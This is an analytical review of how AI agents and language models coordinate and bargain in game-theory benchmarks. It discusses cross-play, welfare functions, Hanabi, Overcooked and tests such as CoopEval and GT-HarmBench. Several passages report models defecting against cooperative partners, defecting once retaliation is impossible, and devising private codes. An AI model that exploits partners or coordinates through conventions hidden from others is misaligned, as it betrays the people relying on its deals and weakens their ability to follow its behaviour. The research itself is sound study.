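A more basic limitation for bargaining is that both agents share a single reward, J. In the concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), no relabelling leaves the payoffs unchanged, so other-play is the same as ordinary self-play. Someone also has to choose which welfare function J represents. Two companies could both use other-play correctly but choose different welfare functions, and their agents could then go to different concerts every time.

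The symmetric version, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), causes a different problem. If J is the sum of the payoffs, both concerts are worth 5, so they are like two identical levers. In a single round, other-play agents from separate runs choose the same concert half the time and average 1.25 each. If they could both see a coin toss and use it to choose, they would average 2.5 each.

Hu and colleagues proved that if one agent uses other-play, its partner can't do better with any other learning rule, so independent designers could all agree to use it. But the proof depends on both agents sharing a reward. In a bargaining problem, a company may gain by choosing a rule that favours its own side.

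### Failures that have nothing to do with conventions

Incompatible conventions are only one possible cause of a low cross-play score. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two others. Training may have gone badly, or an agent may not know what to do in situations it never saw in training.

Their Button Game shows how a lack of experience can look like a coordination problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button turns on an even-numbered light for one animal and an odd-numbered light for the other, so Bob can always work out which animal she saw. Self-play agents still failed with unfamiliar partners, because each Bob had learned only about the lights that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

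Gessler and colleagues suspected that this was also happening in Overcooked, a popular test in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. They trained ten pairs of agents in the usual way. They then trained another ten pairs that started many of their games from situations that had come up when agents from different pairs played together. Each agent still trained only with its own partner. Here are the average scores for the three kitchens where strangers had done badly:

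| Kitchen | Usual training, same run | Usual training, different runs | More varied training, same run | More varied training, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners almost disappeared. The researchers concluded that unfamiliar situations explain most of the failures in Overcooked. That seems right for this kitchen but a little strong for the other two, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. The method works well for diagnosing the cause, but separate companies could not easily copy it, because the extra situations came from games between the same agents that the researchers later tested.

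The researchers then built new kitchens where experience isn't enough. In one, only one cook can see the recipe. That cook can give up points to press a button that shows it to the other, or use a private signal without losing points, such as leaving an ingredient on a certain counter. Self-play agents averaged 154 points with their training partners and −55 with strangers. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. More varied training raised the score with strangers only to −17.

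Ordinary training settings matter too. Many learning algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random while it learns. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, for simple policies, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compared Hanabi agents trained with and without a high bonus. Both kinds scored about 24.5 with their training partners, but with agents from other runs, the high bonus raised the average score from 15.6 to 24.4.

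A higher entropy bonus might therefore have prevented some of LOLA's failures in the concert game with partners it hadn't trained with, but it couldn't have resolved the disagreement between two tit-for-tat agents whose designers gave them different welfare functions.

### Four kinds of stranger

The easiest unfamiliar partner to produce is an agent from **another run of the same algorithm**, since the two agents differ only by chance. If they fail together, the algorithm has probably left an arbitrary choice to luck or produced agents that can't handle small surprises. If they succeed, that is much weaker evidence that they can cooperate with other kinds of partners. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play Hanabi with two agents. One was a leading self-play agent, which averaged 20.99 points with agents from runs that differed only in their random seed but 9.15 with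 people. The other was the best other-play agent, which averaged 15.75 with people.

The agents with the high entropy bonus are an even clearer example, because the bonus made them compatible with each other but no more compatible with people. They cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but averaged only 11.6 points with bots trained on human games, compared with 13.6 for agents without the high bonus.

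When the test partner is **an agent with a different welfare function**, failure can reveal normative disagreement, but only if agents from separate runs succeed together when they share a welfare function. Otherwise, the cause might be a mismatch of conventions. The tit-for-tat agents in the concert game passed this check.

This kind of partner can also show whether an agent is able to compromise. Stastny and colleagues built a version of tit-for-tat that accepts a list of welfare functions. When it detects that its partner is following a different one, it picks again at random from its list instead of punishing. These agents failed only when their lists had nothing in common. But suppose the row agent accepts both welfare functions and the column agent accepts only the inequity-averse one. They end up at Stravinsky, with 2 each. The row agent avoids a deadlock by accepting its partner's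 preferred outcome, but it never gets its 4. A test with only flexible partners would miss this weakness.

**A model from another developer** may differ from the tested agent in conventions, skill, communication style and standard of fairness, all at once. Testing with such a partner is probably the most realistic test for commercial agents, but the hardest to interpret.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had language models solve mazes in pairs. Each model saw only part of the map, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both partial maps. In one game, two copies of Grok-3 read the same coordinates in opposite orders, one as row then column and the other as column then row. So a language model can fail even with its most familiar partner, and a researcher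 needs to know how often this happens before blaming a failure on another developer's model.

Pairing different models sometimes lowered performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Scores also depended on which model spoke first. On a scale where 1 is a solved maze, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second, partly because o3 tended to adopt its partner's vaguer way of describing the maze.

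Results from Hanabi are more encouraging. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) formed teams of one Grok-3-mini and one to four copies of o4-mini. The mixed teams scored between the all-o4-mini teams (11.3 points) and the all-Grok teams (14.9 points). Agents trained from scratch through self-play often do far worse with each other than with their own training partners, but that didn't happen here. Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models and call the evidence preliminary. The in-between scores could also hide some loss from mixing, since adding a better player should raise a team's score anyway. And because Hanabi teammates share the same goal, the result can't show what these models would do if their goals favored different deals.

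When an agent fails with human partners, its habits don't fit theirs, but people also differ from one another. In Hanabi, an established method called off-belief learning averaged 19.7 points with bots trained on human games, but only 5.2 with a bot that follows a written set of conventions popular among human players. Chirra and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 write programs to play the game, and these averaged 19.3 with the first kind of bot and 14.9 with the second. When the researchers gave Claude a description of the conventions, the second score rose to 20.3. A poor score with people may therefore mean only that nobody told the agent which conventions they follow.

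People also bring their own ideas about who should get what. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing models with people at a version of the bargaining table where each player assigns every disc to one side or the other, and both lose 20% of a disc's value if they disagree about it. The human choices came from students in an earlier study, so the human side couldn't react to the model.

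OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b mostly avoided disputes and earned 28.5 points on average, while its human partners earned 32.0. When prompted to be greedy, it earned slightly less (27.3). The smaller gpt-oss-20b also earned 28.5 with the standard prompt, but its human partners earned only 18.8. The larger model played much like a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearest player. Because the layout suggests who should get each disc, the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a partner who rejected that division.

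### Do language models already know each other's conventions?

Neural networks trained from scratch share only their algorithm, but language models learn from much of the same text, even when rival companies build them. Language models may therefore default to the same choices without ever having played together, which would make cross-play between them an easy test.

Some evidence supports this. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions where people coordinate by guessing which answer stands out. The models often matched each other's answers at least as well as people did, and models from the same family did even better. The models did worse than people when the obvious answer depended on culture.

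Chirra and colleagues report stronger results. They asked language models to write programs that would work with independently written partners in the new Overcooked kitchens. Each model could test its program for up to two hours, but only by pairing it with itself. In the kitchen where one cook sees the recipe, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 138 points when paired with themselves and 137 when paired with programs from other runs. Earlier methods had scored at most 46 with unfamiliar partners. Programs written by models from different developers also worked well together.

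The researchers checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and the models did well in two new ones, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The objection about shared text remains, because two models that learned from similar writing could agree on the obvious way to use a kitchen even if it was new to them. Chirra and colleagues grant that shared knowledge may have helped, and point out that people also rely on it when they work with strangers.

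Common training data doesn't guarantee common conventions, though. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses a small game called Cat & Dog, in which Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns them both 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If Bob is a stranger who is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

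Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as naturally meaning cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as naturally meaning dog. Both had been given the rules, and Gemini even noted that there was no real reason to prefer one reading. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help. With this instruction, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to only 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

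These models are older than the ones that did well in Overcooked, and they couldn't test and revise their answers for two hours. But newer models don't always do better at Cat & Dog. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. The goal also matters. When Chirra and colleagues asked models to maximise self-play scores instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Greater ability made the models better at whichever task they were given, including at inventing private codes.

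So the objection is partly right, and how much it matters will vary from game to game. Researchers can check by removing the shared cues, for example by shuffling the options separately for each player or describing the game to one player in English and the other in German. Hayler and colleagues found that a German description changed how some models played Cat & Dog. German also reverses the animals' alphabetical order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). If two models reach a deal only when they see the same list in the same order, they may just be picking the first item.

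In a bargaining problem, even perfectly shared conventions may not be enough to reach agreement. Two copies of one model can still deadlock if the companies using them ask them to use different welfare functions.

### Combining games and partners

A test can include a conflict over terms or leave it out, and it can use familiar or unfamiliar partners. Each combination answers a different question:

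| | Familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| **No conflict over terms** | Can the agents cooperate at all? | Does their way of cooperating work with others? |
| **Conflict over terms** | Can they find an efficient deal together? | Can they agree with someone who expects a different deal? |

Most of the social-dilemma benchmarks pair agents with familiar partners and involve no serious conflict over terms. Hanabi cross-play uses unfamiliar partners, but there is still no conflict over terms. Agents that play a bargaining game in self-play do face that conflict, but they can settle it during training, as LOLA pairs did in the concert game. Only a bargaining game with strangers tests whether agents can resolve a dispute they haven't already settled.

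A low score in that last combination is hard to interpret alone, because unfamiliar situations, private codes and poor communication can also cause it. Researchers can separate these causes by testing the same agents in all four combinations and keeping the two games as similar as possible. For example, they could compare the asymmetric concert game with a version in which both concerts are worth 2 to each player. The players would still have to end up at the same concert, but neither would prefer one concert to the other.

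Suppose, with made-up numbers, that agents achieve 95% of what is possible with familiar partners in both games. With strangers, they achieve 80% in the game without a conflict and 45% in the bargaining game, which has one. Unfamiliarity alone lowers the result by 15 percentage points, and the conflict lowers it by another 35. A researcher who ran only the bargaining game would attribute all 50 points to the conflict.

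## Does a language model's prisoner's dilemma score predict how it bargains?

Dozens of language models can play the same games from the same written rules. Researchers can therefore test directly whether the models that do well in the prisoner's dilemma also do well in games where they have to agree on terms.

Battle of the Sexes is the usual test of whether players can agree on terms. Most studies give it symmetric payoffs, such as (10, 7) if both players choose the first option, (7, 10) if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence of how a model handles the disputes over principle that can arise in asymmetric games.

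### How GPT-4 earned its score

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play 1,224 ten-round games with one another and with copies of themselves. Of these games, 63 belonged to the prisoner's dilemma family and 396 to the "biased" family, in which players gain by matching but prefer different matches. A model's score was its payoff as a share of the most it could have earned if both players had played purely for its benefit.

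| Model | Prisoner's dilemma family | Biased games |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Claude 2 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The two columns rise together, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 means that scores move in perfect step and 0 that they are unrelated. The prisoner's dilemma scores are even more closely related to the scores in two other families. The correlation is 0.91 with "unfair" games, which one player can always win by playing correctly, and 0.86 with "cyclic" games, in which the players can go round in circles. The most likely explanation is that the stronger models were better at almost everything. With only five models, there is little hope of telling whether the two columns also reflect a more specific shared ability.

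The score also rewards defecting against a cooperative partner. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues examined most closely, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. A model therefore scores 0.8 for cooperating with a cooperator and 1 for defecting against one. The researchers paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. When they told GPT-4 in advance what this partner would do, it defected in all ten rounds. They concluded that GPT-4's good results in this family of games came mostly from defecting.

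In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 played with a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. It averaged 5 points per round and would have averaged 8.5 by following the alternation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it kept defecting against a partner that had gone back to cooperating, and scored 10 per round instead of the 8 it would have scored by cooperating. Holding to the option that favoured itself therefore raised GPT-4's score in the prisoner's dilemma and lowered it in Battle of the Sexes.

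When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 got the alternation right from round 5 onwards, but it kept choosing its own preferred option. In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, GPT-4 alternated from round 6 when it was asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Akata and colleagues later had GPT-4 play both games with people, and the same request led to more matching choices in Battle of the Sexes and more mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

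This last result is the study's best evidence that the two games use a common skill, because thinking about the partner's next move seems to help in both. It still doesn't make one score a substitute for the other, since GPT-4 had the highest prisoner's dilemma score of the five models without any such help.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested far more models on far more games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination rates varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85. When models played one another at bargaining games, the average share they demanded stayed between 0.32 and 0.51, whatever their cooperation rate. Affonso suggests that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in negotiation are "orthogonal dimensions of strategic personality",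 meaning that one does not predict the other.

If that is right, a social-dilemma benchmark doesn't predict bargaining at all, but the averages behind the claim are too coarse to establish it. The cooperation rate, for one, averages over ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the "harsh" version, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, while a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 each, more than steady cooperators get, but are scored as cooperating only half the time.

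The cooperation rate also depends on the partners. Nine frontier models, including the four most cooperative in the study, played only against scripted strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 always cooperated in the first round. After that, it cooperated 93% of the time if its partner had just cooperated and 4.5% of the time if its partner had just defected. At those rates, in a ten-round game, it would cooperate about 94% of the time with a partner that always cooperated and about 14% of the time with one that always defected. Its cooperation rate of 71.5% is between the two because it played against a mixture of scripts.

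An average over rounds can also hide a difference in motive. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. That difference would matter to someone choosing an agent to negotiate a deal and then honour it.

The coordination rate is the share of rounds in which the players' choices match, averaged over six games. Two of the games are versions of Battle of the Sexes, and two are versions of the stag hunt, where players count as coordinated even if both settle for the worse equilibrium. Another is a focal-point game with no conflict of interest. The last is matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't, so good players match only half the time.

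Suppose a model always matches its partner in the stag hunts and the focal-point game, and matches half the time in matching pennies. Its average is 0.75 if it matches half the time in Battle of the Sexes, as it would by chance, and 0.92 if it always matches there. The models all scored between 0.62 and 0.85, a narrow range that Affonso reports as agreement, but they could still differ widely in the two Battle of the Sexes games, the only ones that involve a dispute over terms.

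The appendix doesn't settle this question. It gives the rules of every game, but it reports each model's cooperation rate only as an average over all ten cooperation games, with no separate results for Battle of the Sexes.

### Asking for less is not the same as bargaining well

The bargaining figures are based partly on the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100, such as 50 and 50 or 70 and 30, is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. Each player prefers the pairs that give them more, so the game involves almost nothing but bargaining.

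An agent that demands little can still bargain badly, because tokens that neither side claims are lost. Two agents that each ask for 32 leave 36 of the 100 tokens unclaimed. Against a partner that always asks for 50, an agent that asks for 32 gets 18 fewer tokens per round than it would by asking for 50, and its partner gains nothing from the lower demand.

A lower demand sometimes earns more. Suppose the partner asks for 50 tokens in seven rounds out of ten and for 60 in the rest. An agent that asks for 50 averages 35 tokens, because three of its ten demands fail, while an agent that asks for 40 gets 40 every time. The best demand depends on what the partner is likely to ask for, and an agent's average demand carries no information about that.

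The average demand doesn't show how often the players reached a deal. Two agents that always ask for 50 get 50 each. Two agents that each toss a private coin to choose between asking for 10 and 90 also demand 50 on average, but they get an average of only 27.5 each. To judge bargaining from this game, a researcher would need at least the share of rounds in which the demands were compatible and the number of tokens left unclaimed.

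One of Affonso's cooperation games, the commons dilemma, is a Nash demand game over 70 units when it has two players. Each player harvests up to 50 units, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. A comparison between "cooperation" and "negotiation" therefore partly compares two versions of the same game.

Affonso states that a model which cooperates 70% of the time doesn't demand less, but the models that cooperated about that often never bargained with another model. The range of 0.32 to 0.51 comes from cross-play, which covered 16 mostly cheaper models, none of which cooperated more than 57% of the time.

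If anything, the results by developer suggest that more cooperative models demand less. Anthropic's models, which included the most cooperative ones, demanded between 32% and 41% in the Nash demand game. OpenAI's newest models, which included the least cooperative ones, demanded more. Affonso doesn't report a correlation between cooperation and demands, but the dataset is public, so anyone could calculate one for the 16 models that played each other, using cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma alone and payoffs instead of average demands.

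### Do messages help in one game and hurt in the other?

If talking helped models in the prisoner's dilemma but harmed them in Battle of the Sexes, that would be another sign that the games require different abilities. Two studies using FAIRGAME, a program for running such games in several languages, provide relevant evidence.

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) had four models play the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes for ten rounds without messages. Llama 3.1 405B cooperated more as the prisoner's dilemma went on, but its players were still mostly choosing different options at the end of Battle of the Sexes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also became more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, and its Battle of the Sexes players ended up choosing the same option almost every time. GPT-4o grew more selfish in two of the three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, yet it did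 moderately well in Battle of the Sexes.

The researchers described each agent in its prompt as either "cooperative" or "selfish". Pairs of selfish agents did badly in both games. A study that pooled all these agents could therefore find that the two scores are correlated simply because that one word affected both.

The second study, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), let GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each send one message before every move. The researchers conclude that communication increases cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and reduces alignment in Battle of the Sexes.

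The detailed results are more mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages helped Llama in Arabic and in most of the English games but hurt it in Vietnamese. GPT-4o did slightly worse with messages in all three languages. In Battle of the Sexes, messages tended to hurt Llama a little in English and Arabic, and in Vietnamese they helped or made no difference. Messages most clearly hurt GPT-4o. Without them, its players went from almost complete mismatch to moderate agreement over ten rounds, but with them the players improved only slightly.

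The study also ran only a third as many games of Battle of the Sexes (1,420 against 4,320), and the error bars are wide. The contrast in the conclusion depends heavily on one model in two languages. The researchers analysed the length and vocabulary of the messages but not the proposals in them, so we don't know why GPT-4o didn't benefit from talking. The players may need more than one message each to settle a disagreement.

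### Fifteen models on the same six games

Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models mostly defect in one-shot dilemmas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues), a textbook from October 2026, sums up the field as "LLMs cooperate readily but coordinate poorly". That summary relies largely on studies of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and its claim about cooperation no longer holds in general.

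The most direct comparison of the two games comes from Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of one of six two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same decision. Each model played both sides of every scenario once, without messages. Its score is the share of scenarios in which the two sides reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, which is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and matching choices in Battle of the Sexes.

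The average over all 15 models was 0.47 in both games, but the models that did well in one were often not the ones that did well in the other:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 | 0.50 |

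Cobben and colleagues don't report how the games correlate, but their scores for the 15 models are enough to work it out:

| | Correlation with prisoner's dilemma | Correlation with Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.15 | – |
| Pure coordination | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Chicken | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Stag hunt | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Models' prisoner's dilemma scores are almost unrelated to their Battle of the Sexes scores, with a correlation of 0.15. If we leave out Claude 4.5 Opus, which came first in both games, the correlation falls to −0.06. Random variation doesn't explain the weak correlation. When the researchers repeated the tests, a model's Battle of the Sexes score typically varied by about 0.05, while the scores of different models were spread about 0.13 around their average.

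The rest of the table makes the result more believable. Prisoner's dilemma scores correlate with scores in the stag hunt, where cooperating also leaves a player worse off if the partner doesn't cooperate. Battle of the Sexes scores correlate with scores in pure coordination. This pattern suggests that the games measure at least two different things. A general skill at reading payoffs is a hard way to explain it, because that skill should have raised all the correlations.

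These numbers are rough, though, because they come from just 15 models. The true correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6.

To score above one half on Battle of the Sexes, two copies of a model must use the same cue in the scenario to decide which side gives way. If the model instead picks its own side's favourite with the same probability q whichever side it is playing, the copies match with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.68, so its copies must have shared such a cue. Pure coordination also requires finding a shared cue, which may be why scores on the two games are correlated.

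A score well below one half is ambiguous. GPT-5 Nano's 0.23 is what we would see if each copy either insisted on its own favourite 87% of the time or gave way 87% of the time. Negotiators with these two habits would get very different deals from a stubborn partner, but the same score in this test.

A model that has learned to be cautious about weapons may choose to limit them regardless of the payoffs, and its prisoner's dilemma score would count this as cooperation. Battle of the Sexes rarely has an obviously more responsible option.

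Cobben and colleagues left out asymmetric games because these combine the strategic problem with differences in power or information between the roles. This is a sensible way to isolate the temptation to defect, but in bargaining the parties often argue about those differences. Without asymmetric games, the three welfare functions they considered (utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash) select the same outcomes in every scenario outside Chicken, so the study can't detect normative disagreement.

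### When the partner is a copy

All these scores come from self-play, which may itself make scores in the two games differ. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in one-shot games, telling each model that its partner was running the same model. They scored joint results from −1 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible), with 0 set at the result of the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike. In Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), this is the equilibrium from the first section in which each player randomises privately and averages 1.2.

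Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, but some of the smaller ones did very badly in Battle of the Sexes. Gemma 4 e4B, which was middling in most of the games, scored −0.88 there. With the payoffs above, that would mean matching only about 6% of the time. The newer and larger GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and Battle of the Sexes, and at least 0.86 in the other four games. Its scores in the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes are similar, but one model isn't enough to tell whether the two are correlated.

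Sinishaw and colleagues think that knowing the partner is a copy helps when both players should do the same thing and hurts when they should do different things. In the prisoner's dilemma, which is the first kind of game, a model can reason that its copy will choose as it does, which leaves only mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In Battle of the Sexes, one player has to insist while the other yields. The same reasoning can hurt there, because knowing that they are the same gives neither player a reason to take one role over the other.

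So a low correlation in self-play could partly reflect the choice of partner. In cross-play, where a model plays a different model, it has less reason to expect its partner to reason as it does, and both scores might change. None of these studies reports the correlation between the two games in cross-play.

The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can also affect both scores. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of four open models. When they answered directly, the three larger models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and nearly all the models coordinated well in games where they had to match. When the researchers had them reason first, Llama 70B almost always defected, and the other two larger models cooperated much less on average. In the coordination games, one player began to push for the option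 it preferred, and the pair matched less often. A comparison that mixed models answering directly with models reasoning at length might therefore find a positive correlation between the two scores that comes only from the difference in reasoning.

A better estimate needs more models as well as better-matched games. With the 16 models in Affonso's cross-play, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 reliably would take about 85 models. That figure assumes the models are independent, but several versions of one developer's model are not.

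## How do language models do when they must agree on the terms of a deal?

Most of the scores in the previous section came from games in which each model picks a move without making an offer. Other studies let models propose terms, reject them, sign contracts and trade. The models usually reached an agreement, but they were less good at getting something from it for their own side. Some of the games also gave them little to bargain over.

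### Adding a contract to a social dilemma

CoopEval pairs six models in every combination on four social dilemmas and changes the rules of the games to make cooperation worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral names, so that no model could cooperate just because a move was labelled "cooperate". On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

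| Added mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone chooses once | 0.07 |
| Reputation, longer record | New partners each round; players also see how their partners' earlier partners behaved | 0.23 |
| Reputation, shorter record | New partners each round; players see their partners' own past moves | 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with a probability of 80% | 0.59 |
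| Mediation | A mediator with a published plan moves for anyone who delegates to it | 0.70 |
| Contract | Players attach payments to moves | 0.80 |

A game with a contract has four steps:

1. Each model proposes a contract, which lists a number of points for each move. If the number is positive, a player who makes that move receives the points from the other players in equal parts. If it is negative, the player pays them.
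2. Each model votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. Each model decides whether to sign. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs.
4. The models play the game once, with the payments added.

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the contract awards each cooperator 2 points, taken from the other player. A lone defector now ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel.

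Contracts can also create a bargaining problem. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, one player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 10. It has no reason to do so until the other promises it 5 points in return, which leaves both better off. But any promise between 1 and 10 points would also leave both better off, so the players have to agree on the amount.

The contracts in the benchmark are more limited than this, because the payment for a move is the same whoever makes it. When all players make the same move, the payments cancel out. In three of the four games, the group does best when everyone makes the same cooperative move, so a contract can make cooperation safe but can't change how the players divide the gains.

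In the Trust Game, the two players prefer different contract terms. The payoffs, with the investor's first, are (10, 10) if the partner shares, (0, 20) if the partner keeps everything, and (4, 4) if neither cooperates. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay *t* points to the cooperator. If *t* is between 4 and 10, the investor does best to trust and the partner does best to keep everything and make the payment. They end with *t* and 20 − *t*, and both do better than without a contract. The partner would prefer a *t* of 5, which gives (5, 15), while the investor would prefer 10 or more, which gives (10, 10). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects (8, 12), which the contract achieves with a payment of 8. In the repeated game, reaching that outcome required a pattern of occasional defection.

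The results by game, converted to the same scale, suggest that this extra choice may matter:

| Game | Repetition | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Public goods game (three players) | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Trust Game | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Contracts did better than repetition in every game except the Trust Game, the only game in which contracts leave the division open. In most games, all players approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues list contracts in the Trust Game as one of two exceptions, presumably because the rate was lower.

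A dispute over terms is one possible reason. Another is that a contract is harder to write when the two players have different roles. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had trouble with contracts even in a stag hunt, where the players want the same thing. The researchers judged a proposal by whether it made the cooperative moves stable, and in the Trust Game most models' proposals passed only 50% to 67% of the time. A contract with *t* = 7 would fail this check, although it gives both players more than they would otherwise get and wastes nothing. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been offers of an unequal deal.

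The voting procedure also settles much of what the players would otherwise have to negotiate. If two players each approve only their own contract, a random draw picks one, and the loser only decides whether that contract is better than none. Players cannot make counteroffers. Tewolde and colleagues chose this procedure to spare the agents the severe coordination problem of choosing among several similar contracts. The procedure is reasonable for studying whether contracts can support cooperation. But it means that the rise from 0.07 to 0.80 is mainly evidence that models can write and accept rules that make cooperation worthwhile, and only weak evidence of how they would settle a dispute over the rules.

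One result counts against the validity criticism. The six models rank in the same order under contracts as under repetition, except that Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from third to fifth. The two models that scored highest in repeated dilemmas also did best with contracts. However, both rankings come from the same four games, and general competence could explain why they are similar.

### Who paid whom

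The two best models under contracts were versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. They averaged more than 1, which means that they earned more than they would have if everyone had always cooperated. Claude averaged only 0.56. These are their scores by game:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
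| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | −0.31 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Claude's low average comes entirely from the public goods game. Each of three players has 1 point and can contribute it to a common pot. The pot grows by half, and everyone gets an equal share, including players who contributed nothing. Each player ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. The worst result is 0.5, which a player gets by being the only contributor.

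Claude averaged 0.85 points in this game, with a margin of error of 0.62 across three repeats. The repeats can differ that much only if Claude averaged less than 0.5 in at least one of them. (Averages of 1.47, 1.47 and −0.40 would produce these figures.) The game's own payoffs are never below 0.5, so Claude must have lost the rest by transferring points to other players. Contracts transfer whole points, and one point is twice what each player gains from full cooperation here, so a single bad contract can lose a player more than cooperation gains them.

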